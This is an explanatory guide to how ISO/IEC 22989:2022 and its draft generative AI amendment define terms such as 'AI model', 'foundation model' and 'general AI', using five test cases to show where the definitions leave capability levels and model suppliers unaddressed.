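# How formal AI terminology standards define general-purpose and foundation models

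## How AI vocabulary standards work and what to look for in them

An AI terminology standard defines terms such as "AI system", "model" and "machine learning" so that later standards can use them consistently. It sets no duties of its own. The main international example is ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, published in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT made large general models a mass product. Anyone writing or applying a safety requirement for such models needs to know whether the official vocabulary has a term for them, and whether the definition of that term refers to how capable or dangerous a model is.

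### Who writes the vocabularies

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are federations of national standards bodies, such as ANSI in the United States and DIN in Germany. They share a committee for computing, JTC 1, which its *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2025) describes as the place for information technology standards that apply across domains. JTC 1 has a subcommittee for artificial intelligence, SC 42, which ISO dates to 2017. ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat. SC 42 develops AI standards and guides any other ISO or IEC committee that is developing an AI application, so its vocabulary matters to people who write standards for medical software or factory robots.

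Each participating country has one vote in SC 42, as the subcommittee's chair explained in a talk for the European telecoms standards body ETSI (Diab, 2024, *Overview of the AI Standards Program and Novel Ecosystem Approach*). At that point, SC 42 had 39 participating countries, 25 published documents and 35 in progress. By September 2025, it had 49 participating countries, 40 published documents and 61 active projects (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025, *SC 42 Business Plan 2025*). A definition therefore has to be acceptable to several dozen national delegations, and changing the definition of a basic word like "model" can now affect about a hundred documents. Companies have no vote, but their staff take part through national delegations. Outside organisations such as the OECD, the European Commission and the benchmark consortium MLCommons take part as non-voting liaisons.

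Working Group 1 of SC 42, "Foundational standards", is responsible for the vocabulary. A draft of the first amendment, on generative AI, circulated in August 2025, and DIN's project page lists 26 October 2025 as the start date for Amendment 2. Anyone who cites "the ISO definition" of an AI term should therefore say which text they mean.

CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, set up JTC 21 in 2021, mainly to write harmonised standards for the EU AI Act (standards that, once the Official Journal cites them, give a presumption of conformity with the law). JTC 21 and the international committee, SC 42, work together on many projects, including TS 22440, a functional safety specification on which both plan to vote in a joint ballot. But ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists among SC 42's challenges how far this collaboration falls under the Vienna and Frankfurt agreements, the general arrangements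 for sharing work between the international and European bodies. The plan reports only "continued discussions" on this, so an international definition may not automatically become the European one.

### What a definition may and may not contain

ISO and IEC committees follow a common rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives. Part 1 covers procedure and Part 2 covers drafting. ISO (2026) announced a new, single edition of Part 1 for both organisations, in force from 5 October 2026. Part 2 dates from 2021 and appears to be current, since the new Part 1 still cites the 2021 text in a passage reproduced in the Japanese standards bodies' briefing, JISC/JSA (2026).

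Part 2 requires that a definition be able to replace its term in a sentence without changing the sentence's meaning. It also bars a definition from containing a requirement or taking the form of one. Requirements use the verb "shall", recommendations use "should", permissions use "may" and possibilities use "can".

The two rules belong together, as an invented example shows. Suppose a committee wants developers to test the most powerful models before release, and tries to achieve this inside the vocabulary:

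> **frontier model:** model whose training used more than a stated amount of compute and whose developer shall test it for dangerous capabilities before release

If that text replaces the term in an ordinary requirement, such as "The developer shall keep records on every frontier model", the sentence becomes clumsy and creates a loophole. Testing now seems to be part of what makes something a frontier model, so a developer that skipped the tests could argue that its model is not one and that it need not keep records.

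The committee has to split the text between two documents. The vocabulary defines the category, such as "model whose training used more than a stated amount of compute". A separate standard states the duty, such as "The developer shall test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release". A company can conform only to the second document, because the vocabulary contains no requirements. If the committee publishes only the vocabulary, the category exists but no developer has to do anything about it.

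Many definitions are followed by notes to entry, and readers often give these too much weight. Only the definition can replace the term in a sentence, so a note cannot change which things the term covers. Suppose the invented entry had a note saying that frontier models can present severe risks to public safety. Models would still qualify by compute alone, however harmless or dangerous they were. A committee that wants the term to depend on risk has to put risk in the definition.

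According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Best Practices Guide for IT Vocabulary*, terminology work is mostly about concepts and their definitions. The guide also calls for care because JTC 1 writes only in English and national bodies then translate the text. One committee had to give up the term "moniker" because some of the translations were unacceptable. A reader with a safety question could therefore find that a vocabulary lacks the phrase "foundation model" but covers the concept under another name, or that it defines the phrase more broadly or narrowly than expected.

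### How a definition reaches a later standard

A vocabulary standard influences later standards most strongly through a normative reference. The later standard lists the vocabulary in its clause 2, "Normative references", and opens its clause 3, "Terms and definitions", with a sentence adopting the vocabulary's terms. Wherever a requirement in the later standard uses one of those terms, the adopted definition determines what the requirement covers. A committee can also borrow a single concept this way. For example, the scope of ISO/IEC TS 6254, the 2025 specification on explainability, refers to the AI system's life cycle "as defined in ISO/IEC 22989".

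Whether a reference includes a year affects which terms apply. A dated reference, such as "ISO/IEC 22989:2022", brings in only that edition, while an undated one brings in the latest edition and its amendments. Two standards can therefore cite the same vocabulary while only one includes the additions on generative AI.

The second route is copying, which ISO/IEC 22989 does often. It takes "life cycle" from a 2015 systems engineering standard and "automatic" from a general IT vocabulary of the same year, but changes "a process or equipment" to "a process or system" in the second definition. A note under the entry records the change, which is good practice. But ISO and IEC now have two definitions of "automatic", and an engineer might classify the same equipment differently depending on which one they use. A copy also doesn't update when its source changes.

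Finally, a committee can write its own definition. The terms clause of ISO/IEC 22989, like those of ISO and IEC standards generally, begins "For the purposes of this document", meaning that its definitions apply to that document. A committee that finds the international definition of "model" too broad can put a narrower one in clause 3 of its own standard, and the narrower definition applies within that standard. More committee-specific definitions seem likely as the work spreads, since SC 42's new projects include separate terminology for AI in healthcare and a taxonomy for language-processing systems. Readers can therefore start with a standard's own clause 3, then check its clause 2, and open the vocabulary last.

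ISO and IEC have a way of discouraging local definitions. An annex to the new *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) covers the rules for a "horizontal document", whose subject concerns many committees and matters for keeping their documents coherent. The annex lists terminology as one kind of content such a document can have. Other committees are "required to take into account" horizontal documents when they draft their own. Because JTC 1 belongs to both organisations, both must approve the label for its documents. If the document already exists, they consider how many other committees refer to it.

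The cover of the French text of ISO/IEC 22989, *Technologies de l'information — Intelligence artificielle — Concepts et terminologie relatifs à l'intelligence artificielle* (2022, corrected December 2025), has the label "Document horizontal" (horizontal document). The foreword mentions only corrections to the translation and gives no reason for the label. The standard probably has it because it defines basic AI terms that other committees need, including those on health informatics, industrial safety, finance and language, with which SC 42 has joint groups. The 2026 rules are newer than the label, so they explain its present effect better than they explain the original decision. That effect is modest, because a committee can take a definition into account and then depart from it. The label also doesn't make the standard more demanding for AI developers. The scope clause says that the document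 "can be used" in developing other standards, and "can" expresses a possibility in ISO drafting.

### Where the competing terms came from

While SC 42 was completing its vocabulary, other people were naming the new models for purposes of their own.

The term "foundation model" came first. Rishi Bommasani and a large group of colleagues at Stanford University introduced it in August 2021, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, for a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The name describes the model's position as an unfinished base for other things. Their examples included GPT-3 and BERT, a much smaller language model that developers mostly adapted for search and classification. A foundation model does not have to be the best of its time, or dangerous.

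The EU added the term "general-purpose AI" to the AI Act to fill a gap in the original proposal. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 classified AI systems by their intended purpose, which works badly for a model that can serve almost any purpose. Later that year the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, proposed text on "general purpose AI systems". The final Act of 2024 also regulates general-purpose AI *models*. The Act draws the boundary by generality and by use in many downstream products, and it uses the term to allocate legal duties.

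The term "frontier model" spread through policy papers in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) used "frontier AI" for highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Unlike the other two definitions, this one includes risk. In looser use, a frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time, so a model can lose the label when better ones appear, even if it hasn't changed.

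"Generative AI" describes what a system produces, such as text, images, sound or code, though many people treat it as a synonym for all of these terms. A small network that draws only faces is generative but has no general ability, while BERT is a foundation model that was not built to write prose. The difference matters for SC 42 because the committee approached the subject through generative AI, and a committee can publish a great deal about that without having a term that distinguishes strong models from weak ones. In 2024, Diab described the planned amendment as work "to add generative AI", and the list of new work in the 2025 plan uses "GenAI" and "pretrained models" but not "general-purpose" or "frontier".

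### Four questions to put to any vocabulary

1. **Does it name the model, or only the system?** An AI model is the trained component; an AI system is the engineered whole around it. Often one company trains the model and hundreds of others build products with it. If the vocabulary has a usable term only for the system, a requirement that relies on it will tend to land on the product makers, who may have no access to the training data and no way to repeat the developer's safety tests.

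2. **What property sets the boundary?** It could be the kind of output, the breadth of tasks, the training data, the training compute, a measured ability or the likely harm. These differ in how well anyone can check them. A developer can estimate compute before training starts. Breadth of tasks calls for judgement, and a dangerous ability may come to light only when somebody tests for it.

3. **Does it distinguish levels of capability?** "Can perform a wide range of tasks" is true of a model that runs on a laptop and of the strongest model in the world. If both get the same name, a standard that wants stricter treatment for the second has to find the dividing line somewhere else.

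4. **Does any provision depend on the term?** Within a pure vocabulary the answer is always no. The place to look is in the standards and laws that cite it, for a "shall" whose reach would change if the definition changed. Where there is none, a better definition would improve communication and leave everyone's obligations as they are.

### Five test cases

Definitions are easiest to judge when you have something to classify. The following sections use each vocabulary and law to classify the same five products.

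| Case | Description | Difficulty it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | A classifier that sorts e-mail into wanted and unwanted | Almost none. A definition of general-purpose models that lets this in is too wide |
| Protein-structure model | A model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, as AlphaFold does | Outstanding ability in a narrow field |
| 7-billion-parameter language model | A small model with downloadable weights that can write, translate, summarise and code | Broad ability at a level well below the best |
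| Leading 2026 general model | A model at or near the top of its year across most subjects | Broad ability at the highest level |
| Agent product | Software that gives the leading model tools, memory and standing instructions, and lets it carry out tasks | A system whose abilities come mostly from someone else's model |

A definition based on breadth includes the small language model and excludes the protein model, even if biosecurity specialists would rather discuss the protein model. A definition based on peak ability in any one field might do the reverse.

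A small language model's parameter count does not determine its training compute. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens therefore needs about 8.4 × 10²² operations (6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion), while a model of the same size trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²³, more than seven times as many. The two models can fall on different sides of a compute threshold in a law or standard.

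Suppose one company develops the model and another sells the agent product. The developer decided what went into training and which dangerous abilities to test for. The seller decided that the model may open a browser, spend money or run code without asking. Both companies' decisions create risks, and if a vocabulary uses one word for both the model and the product, a standards writer has no simple way to say which company is responsible for which risks.

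## Classifying a present-day model with ISO/IEC 22989:2022

The 2022 text has a category called "general AI", with "AGI" as a synonym, that on a literal reading includes many current chatbots. But the category applies only to systems and has only one level, and another clause of the standard treats every current system as narrow.

### Which text is in force

The December 2025 corrections to the French text of ISO/IEC 22989:2022 concern only the translation, and the ISO catalogue lists the corrected version as French. The English wording of July 2022 is unchanged.

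The "corrected version" label has spread further than the corrections. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard without modification in 2023, and the cover of their English version now has the words "Corrected version 2025-12". Slovenia's standards institute reissued it in July 2026 as SIST EN ISO/IEC 22989:2026. The English pages inside are still ISO/IEC's first edition of 2022, and their foreword lists no corrections, so anyone who cites the 2026 standard is citing definitions from 2022.

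ISO's catalogue lists ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) at CHF 0, so checking its wording should cost nothing. The two amendments are separate documents, and in June 2026 the catalogue still listed both as under development.

### "Model" covers far more than trained AI

ISO/IEC defines "model" (entry 3.1.23) as a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation" of something, which can be almost any object, event or process, or data. SC 42 took the entry from a 2006 standard on simulated environments and added the words "or data". A plastic aeroplane and the equations behind a weather forecast are both models under this definition. A language model fits the definition most easily as a representation of data, because its parameters capture patterns in its training text.

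Whether current language models fit ISO's definition of a model is open to dispute. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) collected more than 80 definitions from governments, standards bodies and other organisations, and searched the academic literature for more. They place ISO's definition among those that treat a model as a representation of something, and argue that this suits current language models badly. After pretraining, GPT-3 could count as a model of its training text, but fine-tuning makes it less faithful to that text, for example by making offensive language rarer. They suggest that the result, if it still represents anything, is an imprecise model of the perfect AI assistant.

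The representation sense comes from an older design, in which an AI agent used a model of the world to predict the effects of its actions and a separate mechanism to choose between them. Clause 5.3 of the standard still describes "model-based" agents that way. In the agent product among the test cases, the language model itself chooses the actions.

This objection is a good reason to reword the entry, but it probably doesn't change how anyone would classify a language model, because the definition is broad enough to include one anyway. The difficulty for a standards writer is that the definition also includes so much else.

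Two narrower entries exclude the plastic aeroplane. A "machine learning model" (3.3.7) is a mathematical construct that produces an inference or prediction from input data, and a "trained model" (3.3.14) is the result of training. But ISO/IEC's own example of a machine learning model is the straight line y = 3 + 7x, which has two parameters, and the same term covers the small language model in the test cases, which has 7 billion. A requirement for all machine learning models would therefore apply to a trend line fitted to sales figures.

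The 2022 text has no entry for "AI model", although the note on datasets (3.2.5) mentions testing "an AI model" and refers the reader to the entry for "model". Sun and colleagues interpret the phrase as a combination of the separate definitions of "AI" and "model". This combination fails the substitution rule because the vocabulary defines "AI" as a discipline, the "research and development of mechanisms and applications of AI systems". Placing that definition before "representation", from the definition of "model", produces nonsense. Readers will understand the phrase, but a committee that wants to cite a definition has to wait for the generative AI amendment, whose draft adds entries for both "AI model" and "foundation model".

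Other sources also tend to neglect the model. Sun and colleagues counted 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms across all their sources, but only 43 of AI models and related terms.

### Where the model ends and the system begins

An "AI system" (3.1.4) is an "engineered system" that generates outputs, such as content or decisions, "for a given set of human-defined objectives". A chatbot meets this definition, but a file of downloaded weights does not seem to, because it generates nothing until software runs it.

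The explanatory clauses support this reading. Clause 5.11.7 describes a trained model as something an AI system uses to make predictions, and mentions standard formats for storing and transferring one as a set of numbers. Clause 7.1, as Sun and colleagues quote it, describes AI systems as containing a model. So SC 42 knew in 2022 that a model could exist and be transferred separately from any product. The closest formal label for such a model is "AI component" (3.1.2), a functional element of an AI system, but that label would also fit many other parts, such as the code that prepares the input.

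The first note to the "AI system" entry is less clear. In the English text, the engineered system "can use various techniques and approaches" to develop a model. When Japan translated the standard, one reviewer objected that an AI system runs a model that has already been developed and does not develop one. The committee kept its translation, according to the comment record from the Japanese Standards Association (JSA, 2023). It understood the English as describing successive steps, first the techniques and then the model. Both readings are possible, so the entry is of little help in distinguishing an AI system from a model.

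This boundary matters for everything that follows, because the standard's categories for breadth apply only to systems.

### What counts as "general AI"

"Narrow AI" (3.1.24) is a type of AI system "focused on defined tasks to address a specific problem". "General AI" (3.1.14) is a type of AI system that handles "a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance".

The small language model, running in an ordinary chat program, can write a letter, translate it, summarise it and produce working code. ISO/IEC 22989:2022 defines a "task" (3.1.35) as an "action required to achieve a specific goal", and the notes include translations and synthetic data as examples of what a task can produce. Those four activities have different goals, so they are different tasks. The program can do many more, which makes its range broad by any ordinary standard. If the user finds the results good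 enough, the program is general AI. It is also artificial general intelligence, because the entry treats the two terms as synonyms.

Few people in the field would accept that conclusion for a model that runs on a laptop. According to a note to the entry, people often use AGI in a stronger sense, for systems that can perform "all tasks that a human can perform". But because this is only a note, it does not change what the term covers.

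The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment that a large group of experts wrote for governments, avoids the difficulty by using separate terms for general-purpose AI and AGI. The January 2025 edition warns readers not to confuse the two and says that several existing models and systems already count as general-purpose. ISO's definition describes something close to the report's "general-purpose AI" but calls it AGI.

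Not all national bodies have read the entry literally. The Japanese reviewer asked for the words "in that case" in the note, because the draft translation seemed to mean that AGI could always do everything a human can. The committee refused and, according to JSA, replied that AGI is always intended to mean a system that can do all human tasks, and that weaker wording would not match the international standard. The English text doesn't support this, since the definition refers to a broad range of tasks and the note includes the word "often". A Japanese engineer who follows the committee's view and a British engineer who follows the definition would classify the same chatbot differently under what is officially the same standard.

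### What "satisfactory" leaves open

The vocabulary defines "performance" (3.1.25) as a "measurable result", which can be quantitative or qualitative. This at least implies that someone has to examine the results, but the definition doesn't specify who should do so or what they should compare the results with. For example, the same translation may satisfy a tourist but be useless in court.

Suppose a tester chooses 20 tasks and considers 80% correct answers satisfactory. The small model reaches that level on 9 of them. If the tester lowers the threshold to 70%, the model reaches it on 15 and looks much more general, although the model itself has not changed. The tester could also average the scores across all 20 tasks, so that high scores on summarization could offset very low scores on arithmetic. The standard has no rule for choosing between these methods or for how many tasks make a range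 "broad".

Counting tasks is also awkward. One note to the "task" entry gives classification, regression, ranking, clustering and dimensionality reduction as examples. These are all types of statistical problem that a statistics package can handle, yet nobody would call such a package general AI. A language model, in the most technical sense, only predicts the next fragment of text. The classification therefore depends on whether people count tasks as a programmer would or as a user would. The user's way seems more sensible for a general category, but the standard leaves that choice to the reader.

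"Satisfactory" is also only a minimum. The vocabulary defines no level between that minimum and the note's "all tasks that a human can perform". The small language model and the leading model of 2026 both fall between the two, and no term separates them. The term "general AI" therefore cannot be used to limit a safety requirement to the leading model.

### Clause 5.2 puts current systems in the other category

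Clause 5.2, "From strong and weak AI to general and narrow AI", explains the origin of the two categories. Philosophers had debated "strong" and "weak" AI, but the clause treats that distinction as irrelevant to people who research and build AI. The terms "narrow" and "general" AI, which suit practical work better, came later.

Vietnam's national edition, TCVN 13902:2023, is a full translation of the ISO/IEC text and is officially equivalent to it. Its version of the clause describes narrow systems as able to solve defined tasks, possibly much better than people can, and describes general systems in nearly the same words as the definition. It classes current AI systems as narrow and leaves open whether general systems will ever be technically feasible.

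Following clause 5.2 would mean classifying the chat program as narrow AI, which conflicts with both definitions. The program meets the definition of general AI because it handles a broad range of tasks, and it doesn't meet the definition of narrow AI because it has no specific problem to address.

The standard's age explains part of this. "Current" meant 2022 or earlier, and committees settle their text well before publication. But GPT-3 could already translate, summarise and answer questions in 2020, so age can't be the whole explanation. The drafters probably had the stronger meaning of AGI in mind when they wrote clause 5.2, but gave the term a weaker definition in clause 3. The Japanese committee's reply is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

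For a product in 2026, the definition should take priority. It fixes what "general AI" means, and whether a product meets it is a question of fact that a sentence from 2022 cannot settle. A company that wanted to avoid the label could still quote clause 5.2, and it would have a respectable case because the clause is part of the main text and has more standing than a note. A committee that intends to use the term would therefore do better to write its own definition than to rely on this argument.

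### The five test cases

The trained part of each test case is a "machine learning model". The differences appear only at the level of the system.

| Case | Category under the definitions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Narrow AI | It has one defined task |
| Protein-structure model | Narrow AI | It addresses one scientific problem, however well it performs |
| 7-billion-parameter language model | General AI when it runs in an open-ended chat program; the weights alone are in neither category | It has a broad range of tasks, if the results are satisfactory |
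| Leading 2026 general model | The same as the small language model | Higher performance has no effect on the category |
| Agent product | General AI, and also an "AI agent" | It has a broad range of tasks and can act on its environment |

Under clause 5.2 all five would be narrow.

The spam filter and the protein model are easy cases that the standard classifies well. Clause 5.2 allows for narrow systems that far outperform people, so a narrow system is not necessarily weak. Nor is it necessarily safe, and the narrow and general labels would not help a biosecurity specialist write requirements for powerful protein models.

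ISO/IEC 22989 defines an "AI agent" (3.1.1) as an automated entity that responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals. This covers the agent product, but arguably also a thermostat. The term "autonomous" doesn't separate the two either, because it applies only to a system that can modify its own goal or intended domain of use without external control. An agent that books travel within limits set by its seller is therefore automated but perhaps not autonomous, even if it works for hours without a person watching.

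A sixth case shows a problem with defining these categories only for systems. Suppose an airline builds a service chatbot on the leading model and instructs it to deal only with refunds and rebooking. The chatbot is narrow AI because it focuses on defined tasks and addresses a specific problem. The model inside can still write code or discuss chemistry, and a determined customer might get it to do so, but the classification reflects only what the airline designed the product to do.

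### Where a model supplier fits

Clause 5.19 groups the parties involved in AI under six headings: AI provider, AI producer, AI customer, AI partner, AI subject and relevant authorities. None is specifically for suppliers of models.

A company that develops a model fits best under AI producer. That role includes AI developers, such as model designers, who turn data and a problem specification into a model. This description suits a team building a spam filter, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no such specification, because its customers will decide later what to use the model for. A company that sells online access to its model could also be an AI provider, since that role includes platforms on which others build. A company that only publishes the weights fits that role less well.

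The standard's roles therefore cover model developers, but none separates them from the people who make products. The separation can matter, as in a Chinese case described by Sun and colleagues, in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court faulted the application's developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components of the application had elicited the content. Under clause 5.19, both the application's developers and the model's developer could be AI producers, so the court could not have used that label alone to determine what each had done.

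The life cycle in clause 6 has a similar limit, because all its stages are those of an AI system. They run from inception through design and development, verification and validation, deployment, and operation and monitoring to retirement, with further stages for continuous validation and re-evaluation. The general definition of "life cycle" (3.1.22) could cover a model, because it applies to any "human-made entity", but clause 6 doesn't set out a separate cycle for one.

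The standard's life cycle stages fit a downloadable model poorly. Its developer can treat publication as deployment, but can't then monitor the model's operation or retire the copies, because they are on other people's computers. Each company that builds on the model starts its own life cycle at inception, after the developer has already made the decisions about training data.

Many of those companies also train the model further on their own data. The standard's term for this is "retraining" (3.3.10), which means updating a trained model with different training data. Clause 5.11.9 discusses it mainly as maintenance, for example when a system's input data has drifted from its training data. Transfer learning (5.11.5) is closer to present practice. It means applying what a model has learned on one problem to another, and the standard's example is using house numbers in street photographs to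 help recognise handwritten digits. Those two problems are narrow and closely related, and the clause has no term for a model that its developer trained from the start for others to adapt.

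## Checking what the generative AI amendment changes

The August 2025 amendment, still a draft in June 2026, would give ISO/IEC 22989 its first entries for "AI model" and "foundation model". Standards writers could then address the company that trains a general model separately from the companies that build products with it. But the new category has no levels, so it includes both small language models and the leading models of 2026.

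### What the draft adds and what it leaves alone

ISO/IEC's *Informationstechnik* (2025) is a 12-page draft in English, although one catalogue lists it first under its German title. It adds 17 entries to clause 3, mostly for techniques, such as "diffusion model", "attention" and two senses of "transformer". The relevant entries here are "AI model" (3.1.36), "generative AI system" (3.1.38), "foundation model" (3.3.19) and "large language model" (3.3.20). The draft has no entry for "general-purpose AI model", "frontier model" or "training compute".

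The amendment lists its edits to the 2022 text in page order. It would change clauses 5.11, 5.12 and 5.18 and add clauses 5.20 to 5.24. It would leave unchanged the passage in clause 5.2 that classes current AI systems as narrow, the entries for "general AI" and "narrow AI", and the roles in clause 5.19. The amended standard would therefore define a foundation model by its wide range of tasks while still describing today's systems, including those built on such models, as narrow.

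The free preview of the draft ends partway through clause 5.20.1, which introduces generative AI, so it doesn't show whether the rest of the amendment mentions frontier models or dangerous capabilities. A cross-reference in the new clause on retrieval suggests that clause 5.24 covers fine-tuning or retraining. An unsigned summary on the page that sells the ISO/IEC draft mentions hallucination, jailbreaks and prompt injection, but not frontier models. The summary isn't very reliable, since it wrongly calls the draft "an international standard". Confirming that the amendment doesn't mention dangerous capabilities would require searching clauses 5.20 to 5.24 of the full draft.

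The gap matters less for the defined terms, because the preview includes all the additions to clause 3.

### A name for the model

ISO/IEC's draft defines an AI model as a "model used in an AI system". In the 2022 text, readers had to assemble the meaning of "AI model" from two entries that don't fit together. The draft definition, by contrast, can replace the term in a sentence. For example, "The supplier shall document each AI model" becomes "The supplier shall document each model used in an AI system", which is still a good requirement.

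The word "model" keeps its 2022 meaning, a representation of almost anything, so only the words "used in an AI system" narrow the category. They exclude a plastic model aeroplane but not the floor plan that a warehouse robot uses to find its way. The entry doesn't require training, so the hand-written rules of an expert system probably qualify too, and the committee may well have wanted that. A standards writer who means only the trained component would do better with the existing terms "trained model" or "machine learning model".

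The word "used" also leaves unclear when a model begins to count as an AI model. Suppose a standard required developers to protect the weights of every AI model against theft. A developer could argue that a model halfway through training is not yet used in any AI system, even though it might be almost as valuable to a thief as the finished model. The argument is fairly weak, because the software the developer uses to test the half-trained model generates outputs for a human-defined objective and so probably counts as an AI system. Still, whether a security requirement covers the model shouldn't depend on how the testing software is classified.

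### "Foundation model", phrase by phrase

Under the draft, an AI model is a foundation model if it "can be used for or readily adapted to" various tasks. The tasks must form a "wide range" and can be "in one or more domains".

The words **"can be used for or"** mean that either direct use or adaptation is enough. BERT qualifies mainly through adaptation, because developers had to train it further for each purpose, while a current chat model qualifies through direct use. The original 2021 Stanford definition referred only to adaptation. The draft's wording suits present practice better, since many people now use a general model as it is, with written instructions.

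The word "can" also makes the supplier's intentions irrelevant. The model inside the airline chatbot from the previous section is a foundation model, even though the chatbot is narrow AI. This is probably the most useful change in the amendment.

The draft doesn't specify how much effort "readily adapted to" allows. A model that a company can adapt to a new task in an afternoon with 500 labelled examples surely qualifies, but it is debatable whether one that needs 50,000 examples and three months of specialist work does. The answer may also depend on who is adapting the model, because a developer can retrain a closed model when its customers cannot. It may change over time too, since cheaper training methods can make an unchanged model easier to adapt. These questions matter mainly for specialist models, because the leading general models qualify by direct use anyway.

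The phrase "wide range of tasks" raises the same counting problem as the entry for general AI. The 2022 entry for general AI requires a "satisfactory level of performance", but the new entry has no performance condition. Some minimum is presumably implicit, since a model that gets everything wrong is useless. In the invented 20-task test, a tester applying the new entry could count any task on which the small model is some help, possibly all 20.

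The phrase "in one or more domains" excludes nothing, because every model works in at least one domain. It is presumably there to stop readers from assuming that a "wide" range must cover several fields.

Researchers adapt ESM-2, a protein language model from Meta, to predict a protein's structure, its function or the consequences of a mutation. These tasks are all in biology, but ESM-2 could still be a foundation model under the draft if they and similar tasks make up a wide enough range. The EU AI Act's category is harder for such a model to qualify for because it requires "significant generality". A biosecurity specialist might welcome the draft's looser wording because it can include powerful biological models. But it can also include a weather model that meteorologists adapt to forecast rainfall, wind and storm tracks, so a requirement aimed at biological risk would need a further condition.

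The entry mentions scale only in its first note. According to ISO/IEC, a "typical way" to build a foundation model is to apply supervised or self-supervised learning to a large amount of data. In self-supervised learning, the training labels come from the data itself, for example when a model learns to predict a hidden word. The note doesn't set a requirement, so a model trained on a modest dataset qualifies if it is adaptable enough, and an enormous dataset doesn't qualify a model trained for a single task. The Stanford definition, by contrast, requires broad training data.

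The note also gives the wrong entry number for self-supervised machine learning. It cites 3.3.20, which is "large language model", instead of 3.3.22. SC 42 will presumably correct this, and the numbering may change again before publication, so copying entry numbers from the draft into another standard is risky.

A second note explains that a foundation model can be part of applications that do not involve generative AI. BERT inside a search engine would be an example. Although the amendment is titled "Generative AI", its most important category, the foundation model, is not limited to models that generate content.

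### Language models and generative systems

The draft defines a large language model as a machine learning model that "encodes the functioning of natural language", has a "large number of parameters", and facilitates a variety of language tasks. It sets no threshold for "large". The bigger version of BERT had 340 million parameters, which was a lot in 2018, but the model in the test cases has about 20 times as many and is now considered small.

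The only reference to compute in the new definitions is a note that large language models can "require significant compute to train". The note gives no threshold and, because it is a note, does not affect what the term includes.

The draft defines a large language model as a type of machine learning model, not as a type of foundation model. Nearly every large language model will also be a foundation model, but some foundation models, such as general image models, aren't large language models. A requirement for large language models would miss those models, so a committee shouldn't treat the two terms as interchangeable.

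A "generative AI system" is an AI system whose techniques and models "aim to generate new content". According to the notes, new content includes new ways of expressing existing information, which can come from the user's input, the data used to build the model, or an outside source such as a database. Clause 5.20.1 accordingly gives a question-answering system as an example, alongside one that writes stories. A program that only translates is therefore generative, although it is narrow.

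As with AI in general, the draft defines "generative AI" as research and development and defines a generative AI system separately. It has no entry for a "generative AI model". A committee that uses that phrase would have to define it, or refer instead to a model used in a generative AI system.

### No levels of capability, and little about safety

The draft does well on the first of the four questions for any vocabulary because it names the model. On the second, it uses adaptability to set the boundary. It falls short on the third because the public text, which includes every new definition, has no terms for stronger or weaker foundation models and does not link a model's scale to its risks.

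There is a reasonable case for leaving levels out. An international vocabulary takes years to amend and needs the agreement of several dozen countries, so any line between strong and very strong models might be out of date by the time it is published. A definition based on breadth should last longer, but later standards will need to add their own condition to limit expensive safety tests to the strongest models.

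SC 42 has other projects that could supply part of what is missing. ISO's list of June 2026 includes ISO/IEC 42102, "Framework for characterizing AI system methods and capabilities", a draft standard then at the voting stage. SC 42 had earlier supported a publication date of 30 April 2027 for it, over an objection from the United Kingdom, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). The same list includes a technical specification, at an earlier stage, on risks in generative AI systems. Both titles refer to systems, so even a good capability scale in ISO/IEC 42102 might describe the finished product rather than the model inside it.

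The planning section of ISO/IEC JTC 1's 2025 document lists a "potential AGI related topic" under "5 years+", which would mean 2030 or later. The topic belongs to the working group on computational approaches, not the vocabulary group. The vocabulary group's plan for the next 36 months includes continuous monitoring of terminology and concepts, so an earlier change is possible but not guaranteed.

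The draft adds two sentences of safety language to clause 5.18, on societal impact. The first describes "AI alignment" as the effort to ensure that an AI system's use and outcomes match human values, expectations and "human-centric objectives". The second describes "safety alignment" as a subset of AI alignment that consists of implementing safeguards in the system and its use.

This is broader than the usual meaning in AI safety research, where alignment mostly concerns whether a model itself pursues what its developers intended. Under ISO/IEC's wording, safety alignment includes both training a model to refuse to give instructions for making a weapon and using a filter to block those instructions in its output. The text also doesn't specify whose expectations count when a user expects an answer that everyone else would want withheld. Because the two sentences are in clause 5, neither term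 has a numbered entry that a later standard could adopt in the normal way.

The answer to the fourth question, whether any provision depends on the term, is no, as it is for every vocabulary.

### Reclassifying the five test cases

The 2022 categories for systems would continue to apply alongside the new ones.

| Case | Foundation model? | Other labels in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No, because it has one task | AI model |
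| Protein-structure model | Probably not if it only predicts shapes; possibly yes if researchers can readily adapt it to other protein tasks | AI model; a product built on it might be a generative AI system |
| 7-billion-parameter language model | Yes | Large language model; a chat program built on it is a generative AI system |
| Leading 2026 general model | Yes, on the same terms as the small model | The same as the small model |
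| Agent product | No, because it is a system; the model inside it is one | Generative AI system, and a "RAG system" if it also retrieves data to inform its answers |

The last row shows the clearest gain. A standards writer could require "the developer of a foundation model" to document its safety tests, and require the provider of a generative AI system to limit what the agent may buy or run. The 2022 text had no suitable noun for the first duty. Clause 5.19 would still have no separate role for a model supplier, so the writer would have to describe the supplier by what it does.

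The protein-structure model was plainly narrow in 2022 but is now harder to classify. It counts as a foundation model if researchers can adapt it readily enough, which takes specialist knowledge to judge. Whether a product built on it is generative depends on whether a predicted structure counts as "new content". The seller's summary of the draft gives molecular structures as an example of generated content, but the notes in the definition list only text, audio, code, video and image. The answer would determine whether a requirement for generative AI applied to a laboratory's software.

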